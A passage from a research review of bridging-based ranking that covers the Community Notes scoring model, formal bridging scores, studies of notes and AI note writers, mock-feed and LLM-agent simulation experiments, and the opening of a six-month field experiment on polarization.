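The model estimates each rater's viewpoint without a list of Democrats and Republicans. It searches for the values that bring its predictions closest to the actual ratings, so people who keep agreeing about notes end up with similar viewpoint values. Bertani and colleagues warn against treating these values as political ideology, since they may also reflect other kinds of disagreement.

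A small example shows how the model differs from majority rule. Suppose the general mean is 0.2 and all raters are equally generous, so their rater terms are 0. Ninety raters have a viewpoint of +1 and ten have −1. A helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0.

| | Note A | Note B |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful ratings from the 90 | 90 | 72 |
| Helpful ratings from the 10 | 0 | 8 |
| Overall share | 90% | 80% |
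| Note's viewpoint (f_n) | 0.5 | 0 |
| Note term (i_n) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Appears under the 84% majority rule? | Yes | No |
| Appears under the bridging rule? | No | Yes |

For note A, the model has to predict 1 for the larger group and 0 for the smaller one:

0.2 + i_n + f_n = 1
0.2 + i_n − f_n = 0

Adding the two equations gives i_n = 0.3, so f_n = 0.5. Another thousand supporters with the same viewpoint would not change i_n, because the note's viewpoint already accounts for their approval. For note B, both groups are 80% favourable, so viewpoint explains none of the approval and i_n = 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

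If the ten opponents had never rated note A, any pair of values for the note term and viewpoint that added up to 0.8 would fit the ratings equally well. The fitting procedure chooses among these pairs by penalising large values, and it penalises the note term more heavily than the viewpoints. With a penalty five times as heavy, the split with the smallest total penalty is about 0.13 for the note term and 0.67 for viewpoint. Note A would then stay hidden until people on the other side had rated it favourably.

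X also counts ratings only from people who have made at least ten, and it filters out those whose ratings diverge systematically from the consensus. This is a little awkward in a system built around disagreement, because the filter could remove thoughtful dissenters as well as careless raters.

*Quality-Sensitive Matrix Factorization for Community Notes* (Goyal, Arora and Goel, 2026) points out that once the model has accounted for ideology, it gives all the remaining raters equal influence, whether they judge quality well or badly, and that this slows agreement. The review *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025) describes research in which even a small fraction of poor raters could keep helpful notes from being published.

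### What formal work adds

Ovadya's idea is that bridging content wins support from people who otherwise disagree, but this doesn't specify which people or how much they must disagree. Each platform defined this differently, and Blair and colleagues argue that the field had neither a fully rigorous definition nor a framework for comparing the platforms' approaches. Their main criticism of Remesh and Polis is that each divides people into groups only once. For instance, a division into left and right would miss a disagreement between homeowners and renters.

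To score comment x, they propose taking another comment y, splitting the participants into those who approve of y and those who don't, and checking how well x does in both groups. They repeat this for every other comment and average the results, which they call a mean split function.

In an example with six residents and two comments, residents 1 and 5 approve of "open the shelter", and residents 1, 2, 3 and 4 approve of "publish the shelter's costs". To score the comment about costs, we split the residents by whether they approve of opening the shelter. One of the two who do approves of publishing the costs (1/2), as do three of the four who don't (3/4). The lower rate is 1/2, and the product of the two rates is 3/8. With more comments, there would be more splits to average.

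Blair and colleagues prove that a score must have this form if it meets three conditions, and that every score of this form meets them:

- It treats all participants alike, whoever they are.
- It stays the same if every participant is duplicated.
- The score over a combined set of comments is the average of the scores over its parts, weighted by the number of comments in each.

The third condition matters most and is also the easiest to dispute. It gives equal weight to the way each comment divides people, so in a forum with fifty comments about parking and one about policing, the ranking would mostly reward agreement between people who differ over parking. Blair and colleagues suggest that moderators or a language model could give trivial comments less weight.

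The theorem doesn't say how to score a single split. Blair and colleagues develop one answer in the spirit of Polis and another in the spirit of Remesh, and they show that each is the only kind of formula to satisfy its own short list of conditions. The Polis-like version, pairwise disagreement, is the easier to interpret. For each split it is

4 × (share of everyone who approves of x and y) × (share of everyone who approves of x but not y)

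For the comment about costs, this gives 4 × 1/6 × 3/6 = 1/3. The formula's result is proportional to the number of pairs of people who both approve of x but disagree about y. There are three such pairs here, because resident 1 disagrees about the shelter with residents 2, 3 and 4. Averaged over all splits, a comment's score is proportional to the total disagreement among the people who approve of it, which is quite close to Ovadya's original idea.

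The Remesh-like version is a family of averages with an adjustable setting. The averages range from the overall approval rate, which ignores groups, to the lower of the two groups' approval rates.

Blair and colleagues tested the formulas on surveys in which French voters marked every presidential candidate they approved of, and the choice of formula changed who ranked first. In 2007, 47% approved of the centrist François Bayrou. Both new formulas ranked him first, while the Polis method ranked him 11th out of 12 because of how it had divided the voters. In 2002, pairwise disagreement ranked first Lionel Jospin, who had 40% approval, while the lower-rate version ranked first Jean-Pierre Chevènement, who had 30% but more varied supporters.

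The new formulas were also more stable when Blair and colleagues hid part of the data. The Polis rankings became noticeably less accurate once fewer than half of the votes were visible. When the researchers imitated how Polis chooses which comments to show people, the Polis rankings based on little data were negatively correlated with those based on the full data. This problem is realistic because the typical Polis dataset contains only about 15% of the possible votes.

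All of this improves the measurement of cross-group approval, but it doesn't show that such approval makes people understand each other better. The formulas also can't distinguish a population with two hostile camps from one with many scattered opinions, though a platform worried about polarization would presumably care more about the two camps.

### What changed when Twitter dropped majority rule

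The 2022 switch allows a rare before-and-after comparison of the two rules on a live platform. Bertani and colleagues compared 8,805 notes and 4,367 contributors from the eight months before the switch and the seven months after.

Before the switch, contributors' estimated viewpoints fell into two clear camps, which gradually became less distinct afterwards. Because the model itself produces these estimates, the researchers also looked directly at who rated whose notes favourably or unfavourably. A score for how cleanly contributors split into two opposing groups fell from 0.740 to 0.649, but negative interactions rose from 32% to 39% of the total.

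Bertani and colleagues suggest that the extra negativity comes from how new contributors earn the right to write notes. They must first give ratings that match the eventual outcome, and rejecting a note is easier than endorsing it, because one obvious flaw is enough to reject it, while endorsing it carefully means checking the sources.

The notes themselves may have improved, but the evidence is weak. Ten independent evaluators judged 80 notes from each period, and the average score rose from 15.5 to 28.8. In such a small sample, that difference could easily be due to chance (p = 0.155). Fewer notes received a verdict under the bridging rule than would have under majority rule.

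The study can't rule out other causes, since Twitter was changing in other ways and more people were joining. An effect of the new rule is more plausible because the pattern held among contributors who were active in both periods, and because a banner had told everyone that majority rule was ending. If the rule did cause the change, it supports Ovadya's claim that people adapt to what a ranking rewards. But the study covers a few thousand volunteers, not the millions of people who read their notes.

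### Few notes appear, and many come late

Requiring agreement across viewpoints leaves most notes unpublished. Only 10.1% of notes on English-language posts from October 2022 to June 2024 appeared to ordinary users (Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues, 2024, *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on social media*). *Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (2025) finds that the share of notes rated helpful has broadly declined since May 2024. Most note writers see most of their notes go unpublished, which may discourage them from continuing.

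Many notes stay hidden because they lack ratings, not because the two sides disagreed about them. *Beyond the Crowd* (2025) covers about 30,000 notes on health, 87.9% of which never got enough votes to leave "needs more ratings". Miller, Baxter and colleagues, who belong to the team that runs the system, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (2026) that a note effectively needs ten ratings to appear, and that 54% of those still waiting in June 2026 had fewer. Even among human-written notes that had ten ratings or a verdict, only 10.4% were rated helpful.

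The notes that do appear are often late. The median delay between a post and its note is 18.1 hours, but the average post with a note takes only 6.25 hours to get half the reposts it receives in its first 36 hours. These figures come from the 2026 journal version of *Community-based fact-checking reduces the spread of misleading posts on X (formerly Twitter)*, by Chuai, Pilarski and colleagues. Only 13.5% of helpful notes have appeared by the time a post reaches that halfway point, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*.

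Waiting for agreement causes only part of this delay, because somebody first has to write the note. For health posts, *Beyond the Crowd* reports a median wait of 10.4 hours for a first note and another 7.2 hours for a verdict, so a faster scoring rule would leave more than half of the delay. Across topics, *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025) reports a median of 6.2 hours from the writing of a note to its publication.

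Since September 2025, X has let outside developers run AI programs that propose notes, while human raters still decide which ones appear. Miller and colleagues credit AI writers with helping to raise the daily number of helpful notes by 86% within about a year. Their own program, the Community Writer, produced 41% of all proposed notes in June 2026 and 52% of those that appeared. When it and another writer both wrote notes on the same post, its note came first 60% of the time.

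Ovadya had hoped that a bridging rule would reward people for writing differently, and the Community Writer is designed around that reward. The team trained one of its models on what raters had previously found helpful. Other models discard drafts that seem unlikely to win broad approval, and the program can delete a note after as few as three ratings if the early signs are bad. It then rewrites some notes that have not yet succeeded. These steps save volunteers' time, and the program's notes used only 22% of all ratings. But the program optimises for what raters across the divide will accept, which can differ from what is true or most important. Miller and colleagues cite a study that found 97% of notes on COVID-19 vaccines entirely accurate, but that study dates from 2024, before AI wrote any of them.

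Arora, Aouidef and Goel (2026) point out in *Community Notes Across Platforms* that raters' time has become the main bottleneck now that writing notes takes little effort. They suggest reusing notes when a claim comes up again. Of 340 claims that had received helpful notes on X, 140 also appeared on Bluesky. Of the matching Bluesky posts, 47.8% went up after the note was available, so a label could have appeared on them immediately.

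Some notes lose their published status because more people rate them once they are visible, so agreement among the first raters evidently doesn't always last. *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reports that ratings jumped by 89.5% right after publication for notes that later disappeared, compared with 17.3% for notes that stayed up.

### What notes do to the posts they correct

Chuai and colleagues found that visible notes reduced later reposts by 61.2% on average. They collected repost histories for 237,180 posts, matched those that received a visible note with similar posts whose notes stayed hidden, and compared how reposts changed in each group around the time the note appeared. The reduction grew from 36.3% in the first hour to 67.4% in the twelfth.

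Over the whole life of a post, the reduction was only 14.9%, because most of the sharing happened before the note appeared. Chuai and colleagues estimate that the reduction would have been 52.3% if every note had appeared two hours after the post. So publishing notes sooner matters much more than making them more persuasive.

*Community notes reduce engagement with and diffusion of false information online*, a separate team's study of posts from March to June 2023, used a different method and found that reposts fell by 46.1% and likes by 44.1% after a note. Chuai and colleagues' estimates for the same months range from 45.6% to 55.2%, so the two methods agree fairly well. In the larger study, notes also raised the odds of authors deleting their posts by 94.3%. Researchers at the University of Rochester and two other universities found that authors were 32% more likely to delete a post with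 a public note than one whose notes only contributors could see.

These are effects of showing a correction. It is unclear how much the bridging rule contributes, because neither study of reposts compares notes chosen by bridging with notes chosen some other way. Notes with higher helpfulness scores, which indicate broader agreement among raters, reduced reposts more. This suggests that the rule may contribute, but better-sourced notes might both score higher and be more convincing, regardless of who approved them.

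None of these studies measured affective polarization either. Fewer reposts of a false claim about immigrants may improve public debate, but a reader who sees the correction could still dislike the other party as much as before. The nearest evidence, on replies, isn't encouraging. *Community Fact-Checks Trigger Moral Outrage in Replies to Misleading Posts* (2024) compares replies to 1,339 misleading posts before and after a note appeared. Anger in replies rose by 13.2% and moral outrage by 16.0%, according to *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*.

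The result shows that content can win approval from both sides and still make the replies beneath it more heated. People may have been angry at the author for misleading them rather than hostile to a party, and their anger may have been justified. A content-based ranking that penalised moral outrage would push many of those replies down.

### From notes to ordinary posts

Meta, TikTok and YouTube have introduced systems similar to Community Notes. Meta's version also publishes a note only if contributors who normally disagree find it helpful, according to the University of Notre Dame's *Facebook Community Notes*. These systems use the rule to select corrections. Using it to rank the posts themselves is a bigger step, because a feed covers every subject and people like posts for many reasons.

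Some of the internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen leaked in 2021 suggest that Facebook tested ranking comments by approval from diverse audiences. *Social media algorithms can be redesigned to bridge divides* (Thorburn and Ovadya, Nieman Lab, 2023) reports that the comments which drew positive reactions from a diverse audience were better ones, and that users flagged them far less often for bullying, hate or incitement to violence.

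This evidence is encouraging but thin. Thorburn and Ovadya, who advocate bridging, give no figures and don't describe how the tests worked. The result also shows only which comments the signal picks out, not whether readers who saw more of those comments felt differently about the people they disagreed with.

Main feeds still mostly rank posts by engagement. In 2023 Thorburn and Ovadya wrote that Facebook and X had used bridging only outside the main feed. X's documentation from January 2026 describes a "For You" score built from predicted engagement. The Diverse Approval ranking in Stray and colleagues' field experiment reordered ordinary posts, but it used predicted approval.

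In *Bridging in Social Media Feeds Censors Controversial Topics*, Milli, Thorburn and colleagues (2024) used data on 70 million web addresses shared on Facebook to explore what could happen if a platform applied the rule to everything. They found that a simple version of bridging could raise the quality of the top-ranked websites, but could also push down links about controversial topics.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Suppose a feed has room for two of these four articles and ranks each article by the lower of the two sides' approval rates.

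| Article | Liked by side A | Liked by side B | Lower rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescued dog | 60% | 58% | 58% |
| Soup recipe | 50% | 52% | 50% |
| Careful report on abortion law | 35% | 30% | 30% |
| Attack on one side of the abortion debate | 70% | 10% | 10% |

The dog and soup posts rank highest. The rule correctly ranks the careful report above the attack, but neither gets into the feed. Ovadya wanted bridging to reward good content on divisive topics, and here it rewards avoiding them. "Censors" is a strong word for this, since nobody removes the report. But people see only a tiny fraction of what is posted, so ranking a post low enough has much the same effect as removing it.

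Bertani and colleagues cite research suggesting that more polarizing posts are less likely to get a note that both sides accept. Chuai and colleagues found that notes have a smaller effect on political posts. Requiring approval from both sides may therefore have the least effect on the most divisive subjects.

Milli, Thorburn and colleagues suggest that platforms wanting to keep all topics represented should take topic into account when ranking. One way is to compare articles only with others on the same topic. The dog article would still rank above the soup article, but the careful report would now be compared only with the attack, and would rank above it. A feed with one place for each topic would show the dog article and the careful report.

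A platform would then have to decide how finely to divide topics and how much of the feed to give each one. If "abortion" and "soup" both fell under "health and family", posts about soup would again outrank posts about abortion. The platform could keep each topic's share of the feed the same as under its existing ranking, so that bridging would change only which posts represent the topic. That seems a reasonable starting point, although the existing shares are partly a product of engagement ranking.

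## Tests on prototypes, mock feeds and simulated users

Changing the order of posts on a live platform is slow and expensive, so much of the early evidence on bridging comes from mock-ups and simulations. Some researchers showed people a mock comment section or feed for a few minutes and then asked them questions. Others built a small artificial platform and used language models to simulate its users.

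### Reordered comments on two news articles

Saltz and colleagues tested their classifiers for constructiveness, curiosity and personal stories with 460 news readers in the United States. Each reader saw two comment sections from the *New York Times*, one on a list of the city's 100 best restaurants and one on an opinion essay about political delusion. The control group saw ten comments in the newspaper's own order. The other three groups each saw the ten comments that scored highest on one of the three qualities. The essay had 1,317 comments, so each group read a different set of ten.

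Readers spent a minute or two on each page and then rated the comments. The table shows the average ratings for the political essay, with p-values in brackets. A p-value is the probability of seeing a difference from the control group at least this large if the ranking had no effect.

| Rating | Scale | Control | Curiosity | Constructiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A newcomer would get hostile replies | 1–5 | 4.53 | 4.16 (.03) | 4.14 (.02) |
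| Others would treat me with respect | 1–4 | 1.75 | 2.07 (.038) | 2.04 (.08) |
| Informative | 1–4 | 2.13 | 2.65 (<.001) | 2.69 (<.001) |
| Trustworthy | 1–4 | 1.89 | 2.33 (.001) | 2.35 (<.001) |
| Interesting | 1–4 | 2.21 | 2.59 (.049) | 2.63 (.027) |
| Commenters favour Republican voters | 1–5 | 2.24 | 2.50 (.21) | 2.62 (.033) |

The p-value for respect under curiosity is .38 in the paper's text but .038 in its statistical table. A value of .38 would mean no detectable effect, but it is almost certainly a misprint, because .038 fits the size of the difference.

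The gains in informativeness and trust are the most convincing, because they are about half a standard deviation and their p-values are low enough to remain significant after a correction for testing several outcomes. The other significant results have p-values between .02 and .05. With eight independent outcomes, there would be about a one-in-three chance of getting at least one such result by luck. Even on the improved pages, readers still thought a newcomer was more than "somewhat likely" to get hostile replies, and their trust ratings stayed closer to "somewhat untrustworthy" than to "somewhat trustworthy".

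Ranking by personal stories made no significant difference for the political essay, where some readers found the stories emotional or biased. For the restaurant list, it made the comments seem more informative (p = .018), as did ranking by constructiveness (p = .004). Ranking by curiosity didn't help there because it showed people questions when they wanted recommendations. These results are a problem for a formula like the one Stray and colleagues later used, which gives personal stories and curiosity the same weight whatever the subject.

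None of the rankings significantly changed how likely readers were to look at the comments on a similar article in future. This would matter to a platform, because readers can respect a comment section without returning to it. Many readers found the constructive comments too long, and one described them as "a little exhausting to read it all".

The comments probably caused the differences between groups, but the particular ten comments on that particular essay may matter as much as curiosity or constructiveness in general. The control wasn't an engagement ranking, since Saltz and colleagues describe the newspaper's order as reverse-chronological. The question about Republicans asked how the commenters seemed to feel about Republican voters, so a reader could notice that the commenters were being fairer to Republicans and still dislike Republicans as much as before.

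### A mock feed of political posts

Jia, Lam and colleagues (2023), in *Embedding Democratic Values into Social Media AIs via Societal Objective Functions*, measured readers' own feelings. Their ranking is close to content-based bridging, but it doesn't use Perspective. They started from a survey measure of anti-democratic attitudes, which has eight parts:

- dislike of opposing partisans
- support for undemocratic practices
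- support for partisan violence
- support for undemocratic candidates
- opposition to bipartisan cooperation
- distrust of people in general
- reluctance to have contact with opposing partisans
- biased evaluation of politicised facts

The survey measures people, so the researchers had to adapt it to posts. Two of them read 405 political Facebook posts and rated how strongly each post would promote each of the eight attitudes in its audience, from 1 (not at all) to 3 (strongly). The ratings add up to a score between 8 and 24, and the feed shows the lowest-scoring posts first. For dislike of opposing partisans, a post got a 2 if it contained either partisan name-calling or "emotion or exaggeration", and a 3 if it contained both. An emotional post could therefore rank lower without insulting anyone, much as it would under Perspective's penalty for moral outrage.

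The two raters agreed closely, with a Krippendorff's alpha of .895, compared with .532 for moral outrage among the raters who trained together for Perspective. But the two raters had written the rating rules themselves, so people who hadn't written them might agree less.

In March 2023 the researchers randomly assigned 1,380 Democrats and Republicans to one of six versions of a 60-post feed called PolitiFeed, or to no feed at all. People spent an average of about seven minutes on the feed. They then rated the other party on a feeling thermometer. The researchers reversed the scale, so a higher number means more animosity. The table compares each group with the group whose feed was ranked by engagement.

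| What people saw | Difference in animosity (degrees) | p |
|---|---|---|
| No feed | −8.1 | <.001 |
| Anti-democratic posts at the bottom | −5.0 | .02 |
| Chronological order | −4.8 | .02 |
| Anti-democratic posts replaced | −4.5 | .04 |
| Anti-democratic posts blurred behind a warning | −3.2 | .10 |
| Balance of liberal and conservative posts | −1.0 | .65 |

Moving anti-democratic posts to the bottom lowered animosity by 0.25 SD compared with the engagement ranking. But chronological order did just as well, and people who saw no feed had the least animosity. Most likely, a page of popular political posts makes people angrier at the other side, and a better order avoids some of this. There is no sign that the new ranking made anyone warmer than they would have been with no feed. Ovadya's objection to chronological feeds was that they do little to change what people write, which can't be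 examined in a seven-minute test of readers.

Jia and colleagues say they applied a Bonferroni correction, which sets a stricter standard when researchers make many comparisons, but their printed p-values match uncorrected tests. For example, a difference of 4.97 with a standard error of 2.11 gives a p-value of about .02 before any correction. With a correction for all 21 pairs of groups, only the no-feed group would differ significantly from the engagement group.

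The researchers repeated the main comparison in June 2023 with 558 new participants and added a version of the feed that GPT-4 had scored using the same rating rules. GPT-4's scores had a rank correlation of .75 with the human scores on 200 posts set aside for testing. Animosity averaged 74.8 degrees with the engagement ranking, 69.0 with the human scores and 69.3 with GPT-4's.

Democrats were more satisfied with the reordered feed than with the engagement feed (by 0.25 SD), Republicans were about equally satisfied with both, and reading time did not differ significantly. Blurring posts behind a warning raised concerns about freedom of speech by 0.72 SD compared with the engagement feed, whereas moving or replacing posts did not. None of the feeds changed support for undemocratic practices, such as refusing to accept a lost election.

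A drop of five or six degrees is large compared with the 1.5 degrees by which the thermometer gap narrowed in Stray and colleagues' field experiment, though the two measures differ. PolitiFeed contained only political posts, while Jia and colleagues cite estimates that politics makes up about 6% of tweets and 2% of Facebook posts. They also asked people about the other party immediately after they had read the feed. So the experiment shows that the order of posts can change how people feel just after reading an entirely political feed, but not whether the change lasts until the next day.

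### Balanced votes and changes of belief

Burton, Herzog and Lorenz-Spreen (2024) ran a similar test of diverse approval in *Simple changes to content curation algorithms affect the beliefs people form*. They first had 497 people vote on short arguments about six topics, with twelve arguments per topic. Some topics were matters of opinion, such as whether all public bathrooms should be gender neutral, and others were forecasts, such as whether July 2023 would be the hottest July on record. A new group of 1,000 people then rated their belief about each topic from 0 to 100, read three of the arguments and rated their belief again.

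The bridging version showed the three arguments with the most even ratio of liberal to conservative upvotes. Burton and colleagues found partial support for their prediction that this would bring beliefs closer together. The bridging version contrasted most clearly with a personalised engagement ranking, which showed liberals and conservatives the arguments their own side had upvoted most. People in that group viewed the arguments favourably but ended up with more polarised and less accurate beliefs than people in any other group.

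An even ratio is a crude measure of diverse approval because it ignores how many people approve. An argument with 5 upvotes from each side would rank above one with 90 from liberals and 80 from conservatives, though the lower-rate and product rules would both prefer the second. The outcome also differs from what Ovadya and Thorburn wanted, since they don't ask people to believe the same things. Burton and colleagues add that agreement can be a poor goal when a question has a right answer, because a group can converge on the wrong one.

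### Simulated platforms

Participants in these experiments couldn't change what anyone else in their group saw. On a real platform, likes affect the ranking, and people decide whom to follow partly based on what it shows them. Researchers have tried to reproduce this feedback loop with agents, which are language models given a written description of a person and instructions to act as that person would.

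Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues (2023), in *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models*, created 500 agents with OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and based their descriptions on respondents to the American National Election Study, a large survey of American voters. Some agents shared news stories from 1 July 2020 with a comment, and other agents then liked or replied to the posts their feed showed them. The simulation covered roughly one day on three platforms. On the bridging platform, a post's rank depended on how many likes it got from members of the party opposed to its author's.

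The table turns their results for cross-party contact into percentages. Toxicity is Perspective's score for what the agents wrote.

| Feed | Toxicity | Comments that crossed party lines | Likes that crossed party lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popular posts from followed accounts | 0.09 | 6% | 2% |
| Popular posts from everyone | 0.13 | 15% | 11% |
| Posts that the other party liked | 0.07 | 67% | 41% |

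Showing agents popular posts from everyone increased contact between the parties but made the conversation more toxic. Bridging increased contact far more and had the lowest toxicity of the three feeds. Proponents would hope for this result, because it suggests that a platform can bring the two sides into contact without making them fight.

Part of the result follows from the rule itself, though, because a feed that selects posts for their likes from the other party will naturally collect more of those likes. The rule also doesn't require approval from the author's own side, so a Republican's attacks on other Republicans could reach the top on Democratic likes alone. The fall in toxicity is the more interesting finding, but Törnberg and colleagues report a single figure for each platform, with no margin of error. They relied on automated measures and had not yet asked people to judge the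 conversations.

A later simulation had less hopeful results. In *Can We Fix Social Media?*, Larooij and Törnberg (2025) also used 500 agents based on the same survey, but with GPT-4o-mini. The agents built a network over 10,000 steps by posting, reposting and following one another. Each agent's feed had ten posts, five from accounts it followed and five from other accounts. The basic version filled the second five with posts that had many reposts, while the bridging version used posts that scored high on Perspective's bridging attributes for empathy and reasoning.

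Bridging made the network slightly less divided. On an index that runs from −1, if agents follow only their own side, to 1, if they follow only the other side, the network moved from −0.84 to −0.74. This means that about 13% of follows crossed party lines instead of 8%. Each figure is an average of five runs, and one of the five baseline runs also came out at −0.74, so the improvement isn't much bigger than the variation between runs. Bridging was also the only one of six changes that substantially weakened the link between having extreme views and getting followers and reposts, though that link was weak to begin with (correlations of about 0.1).

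Inequality in followers rose slightly by the researchers' main measure, the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if everyone has the same number of followers and 1 if one user has them all. Larooij and Törnberg attribute this to a narrow set of high-scoring posts taking up much of the attention. Yet the most-followed agent had fewer followers than in the basic version (168 against 203). The average number of followers also fell, from 6.9 to 5.9.

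Switching to chronological order spread attention much more evenly but strengthened the link between extreme views and influence. Showing agents more posts from the other party did almost nothing, because they kept engaging with their own side. Larooij and Törnberg deliberately made each change stronger than a real company would, and they concluded that the problems may come from how social networks grow, not from ranking algorithms. Their evidence for this is weaker than they suggest. They write that the problems arose without recommendation algorithms, but half of each feed in their basic version consisted of recommended posts that were already popular. The chronological version supports their conclusion better, since its network was just as divided.

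### Whether simulated users behave like people

Neither simulation measured how agents felt about the other party, and it's hard to say what such a measurement would mean. Their results also depend on the model. An agent described as a Republican may follow other Republicans because real Republicans do, or because the model has learned a stereotype of how Republicans behave.

The politeness of simulated users is a particular problem for research on bridging, because a simulation will make bridging look easier than it is if its agents make peace more quickly than people do. Companies train their models to be courteous, and Törnberg and colleagues acknowledged that this could bias their results. However, the toxicity on their second platform was close to the average for American Twitter. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) notes that simulated social media discussions often drift toward consensus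 where real ones would stay in conflict. In a comparison of customer-style conversations with AI agents, *Lost in Simulation* (2026) reports that simulated users said things like "please" or "thank you" in 39.2% of their turns, against 19.9% for real users.

*Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues, 2025) is the most direct test of the language. The researchers had nine openly available models write replies to real posts from X, Bluesky and Reddit, then trained software to tell these replies from human ones. Even after they tuned the models to sound human, the software was right 70–80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Toxicity was among the most useful clues on all three platforms, which is a problem for simulations that use toxicity as an outcome. The models were mostly small, and today's are far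 more capable, but greater capability may not make the replies more human-like. A much larger model in the test was no more human-like than the small ones, and models trained to follow instructions did worse than those that weren't.

*The Collective Turing Test* (2025) argues, more optimistically, that models can generate realistic group discussions. The two findings are compatible. Pagan and colleagues point out that people are poor at spotting differences that software detects, so a generated conversation can look realistic to a reader and still contain too much or too little anger.

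Small choices by researchers can also change a simulation's outcome. In *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations*, Ye, Cao and colleagues (2026) ran a social network of 100 agents and changed only whether each agent's description was a bulleted list or a paragraph. They measured how strongly agents interacted with others who shared their views, on a scale from −1 to 1. The change in format shifted this measure by 0.194 with GPT-5.2 and by only 0.002 with Claude Haiku 4.5. Larooij and Törnberg used a different index, so the numbers aren't directly comparable, but it's unclear whether a shift of 0.10 from bridging would survive a rewrite of the prompts.

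Larooij and Törnberg repeated their basic simulation with two other models and saw the same general patterns, but they don't report doing this for the bridging version. That check would be useful because changing the model can change the result. In *EASE Configuration Facilitates A Reproducible Science of LLM Social Simulations* (2026), Sarangi, Puelma Touzel and colleagues reproduced another team's simulation of echo chambers, in which agents came to share their neighbours' opinions. The pattern disappeared when they replaced GPT-4o-mini with a small Qwen model.

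Sarangi and colleagues also found that a simulation's settings can hide the effect of a ranking. They compared a recommendation algorithm with a chronological feed and saw no difference in activity when agents could take at most 12 actions per turn, because nearly all of them hit the limit. When the limit was 20, agents took 16.9 actions with the recommended feed and 15.6 with the chronological one. Both numbers are unrealistically high for someone looking at ten posts. When the researchers told agents to behave more realistically, activity fell to about two actions and the difference between the feeds shrank or vanished.

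The best way to settle such doubts is to test the same change on agents and on people. *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (Li, Wertz and colleagues, 2026) did this by adding verified news posts to simulated users' feeds and comparing the result with an earlier experiment on people. Attention to news rose in both, by a similar amount relative to how much news was added. Moving two news posts to the top of the feed, instead of placing them at random, raised news from 7.6% to 40.8% of agents' likes, comments, reposts and follows. The study had no human results to compare with that much larger effect, and each agent processed its whole feed at once, without the scrolling that makes position matter to people.

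This is encouraging for simulations that predict what people will click on. The claim that bridging changes how people regard their opponents is harder to test this way, because no one knows how to check what a model playing a Democrat feels about Republicans, if it feels anything. Simulations can still help researchers identify possible side effects, such as attention concentrating on a few high-scoring posts, and compare many designs cheaply before trying one on people.

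## The six-month field experiment: effects on polarization

Stray and colleagues tested five alternative rankings on the real feeds of 9,386 Americans during the 2024 presidential campaign and the months after it. On average across the five rankings, participants' affective polarization fell by 0.027 standard deviations compared with a control group. The effect is small and the evidence for it is weaker than it first appears, but the experiment was the first to compare several such rankings on several platforms at once.

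### From a contest to five rankings

The project, called the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, began as a contest. In January 2024 Stray and colleagues offered $60,000 in prizes for ranking algorithms that might make social media better for society, and promised to test the best ones on real users. A panel of academic judges chose eight finalists from the 21 entries. Recruiting participants turned out to be slow and expensive, so the team tested only three of the finalists. It also tested two rankings of its own choice, both based on Perspective.

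Participants installed a Chrome extension. When they opened Facebook, X or Reddit on a computer, the extension sent the first posts in the feed to the team's server, which could reorder, remove or add posts before the page appeared. The control group's posts also went through the server but came back in their original order. The server took half a second to respond in every group, so a slower feed couldn't explain a difference between groups. Including other delays, everyone's feed loaded about one or two seconds late. To avoid driving people away, the team phased in the delay over two weeks, during which it left the content of everyone's feed unchanged.

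| Ranking | What it did | People | Start in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Left the platform's order alone | 2,729 | |
| Uprank Bridging | Reordered posts and comments by Perspective's welcome qualities | 1,312 | 6 September |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, but took points off for unwelcome qualities | 1,400 | 6 September |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | 1,391 | 6 October |
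| Diverse Approval | Replaced political and social posts with ones predicted to appeal to both parties | 1,433 | 5 October |
| Add News | Inserted news from reliable outlets | 1,444 | 5 October |

The last three rankings did not reach Facebook until 21 October. The group sizes add up to 9,709, not 9,386, apparently because the groups include people who never completed the first survey.

Challenging Stereotypes rests on research showing that partisans think their opponents are more extreme and more alike than they really are. GPT-4o searched posts from several hundred accounts, pages and forums for "ideologically surprising" ones. The team's examples include Texas producing more solar energy than California and a well-known liberal expressing doubts about immigration. The ranking also used posts that a participant would probably disagree with from a source they usually agreed with, or the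 reverse. It inferred each participant's views from their answers on nine issues in the first survey.

Diverse Approval used predicted approval instead of real votes. GPT-4o-mini rated from 1 to 5 how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average member of each party would find a post. A post needed at least a 3 for both parties, and its score was the lower of the two ratings. The team didn't systematically check these ratings against what partisans actually like. It did check the separate classifier used to identify political posts, which agreed with human labels on 89.3% of a test set of posts from X.

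The replacement posts came from news outlets with little political slant, civil society groups, governors and members of Congress, and everyone drew from the same pool. While this ranking ran, the team widened the range of news sources in late October, cut the maximum age of posts from five days to one after the election, and removed local politics in mid-November. Until 21 October, a bug kept the ranking from working at twitter.com, though it worked at x.com. So a weak result for Diverse Approval could reflect the model's guesses or the choice of posts rather than a flaw in the idea of ranking by approval from both sides.

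Add News, which isn't bridging-based ranking in either sense, took posts from 95 outlets that the rating services NewsGuard and Ad Fontes consider reliable. A quarter of the selection came from left-leaning outlets, a quarter from right-leaning ones and half from moderate ones. The ranking then picked the posts closest in topic to what each person had been seeing, up to 15% of the feed. Its designers mainly wanted people to know more about public affairs.

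### What the surveys measured, and when

*Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, 2024), the study's entry in a public registry, listed ten primary outcomes before the first ranking started. One was affective polarization, which the team measured with four questions. Two of the questions were feeling thermometers, one for voters of each party, and the other two asked how comfortable participants were with having friends from each party, on a scale from 1 to 7.

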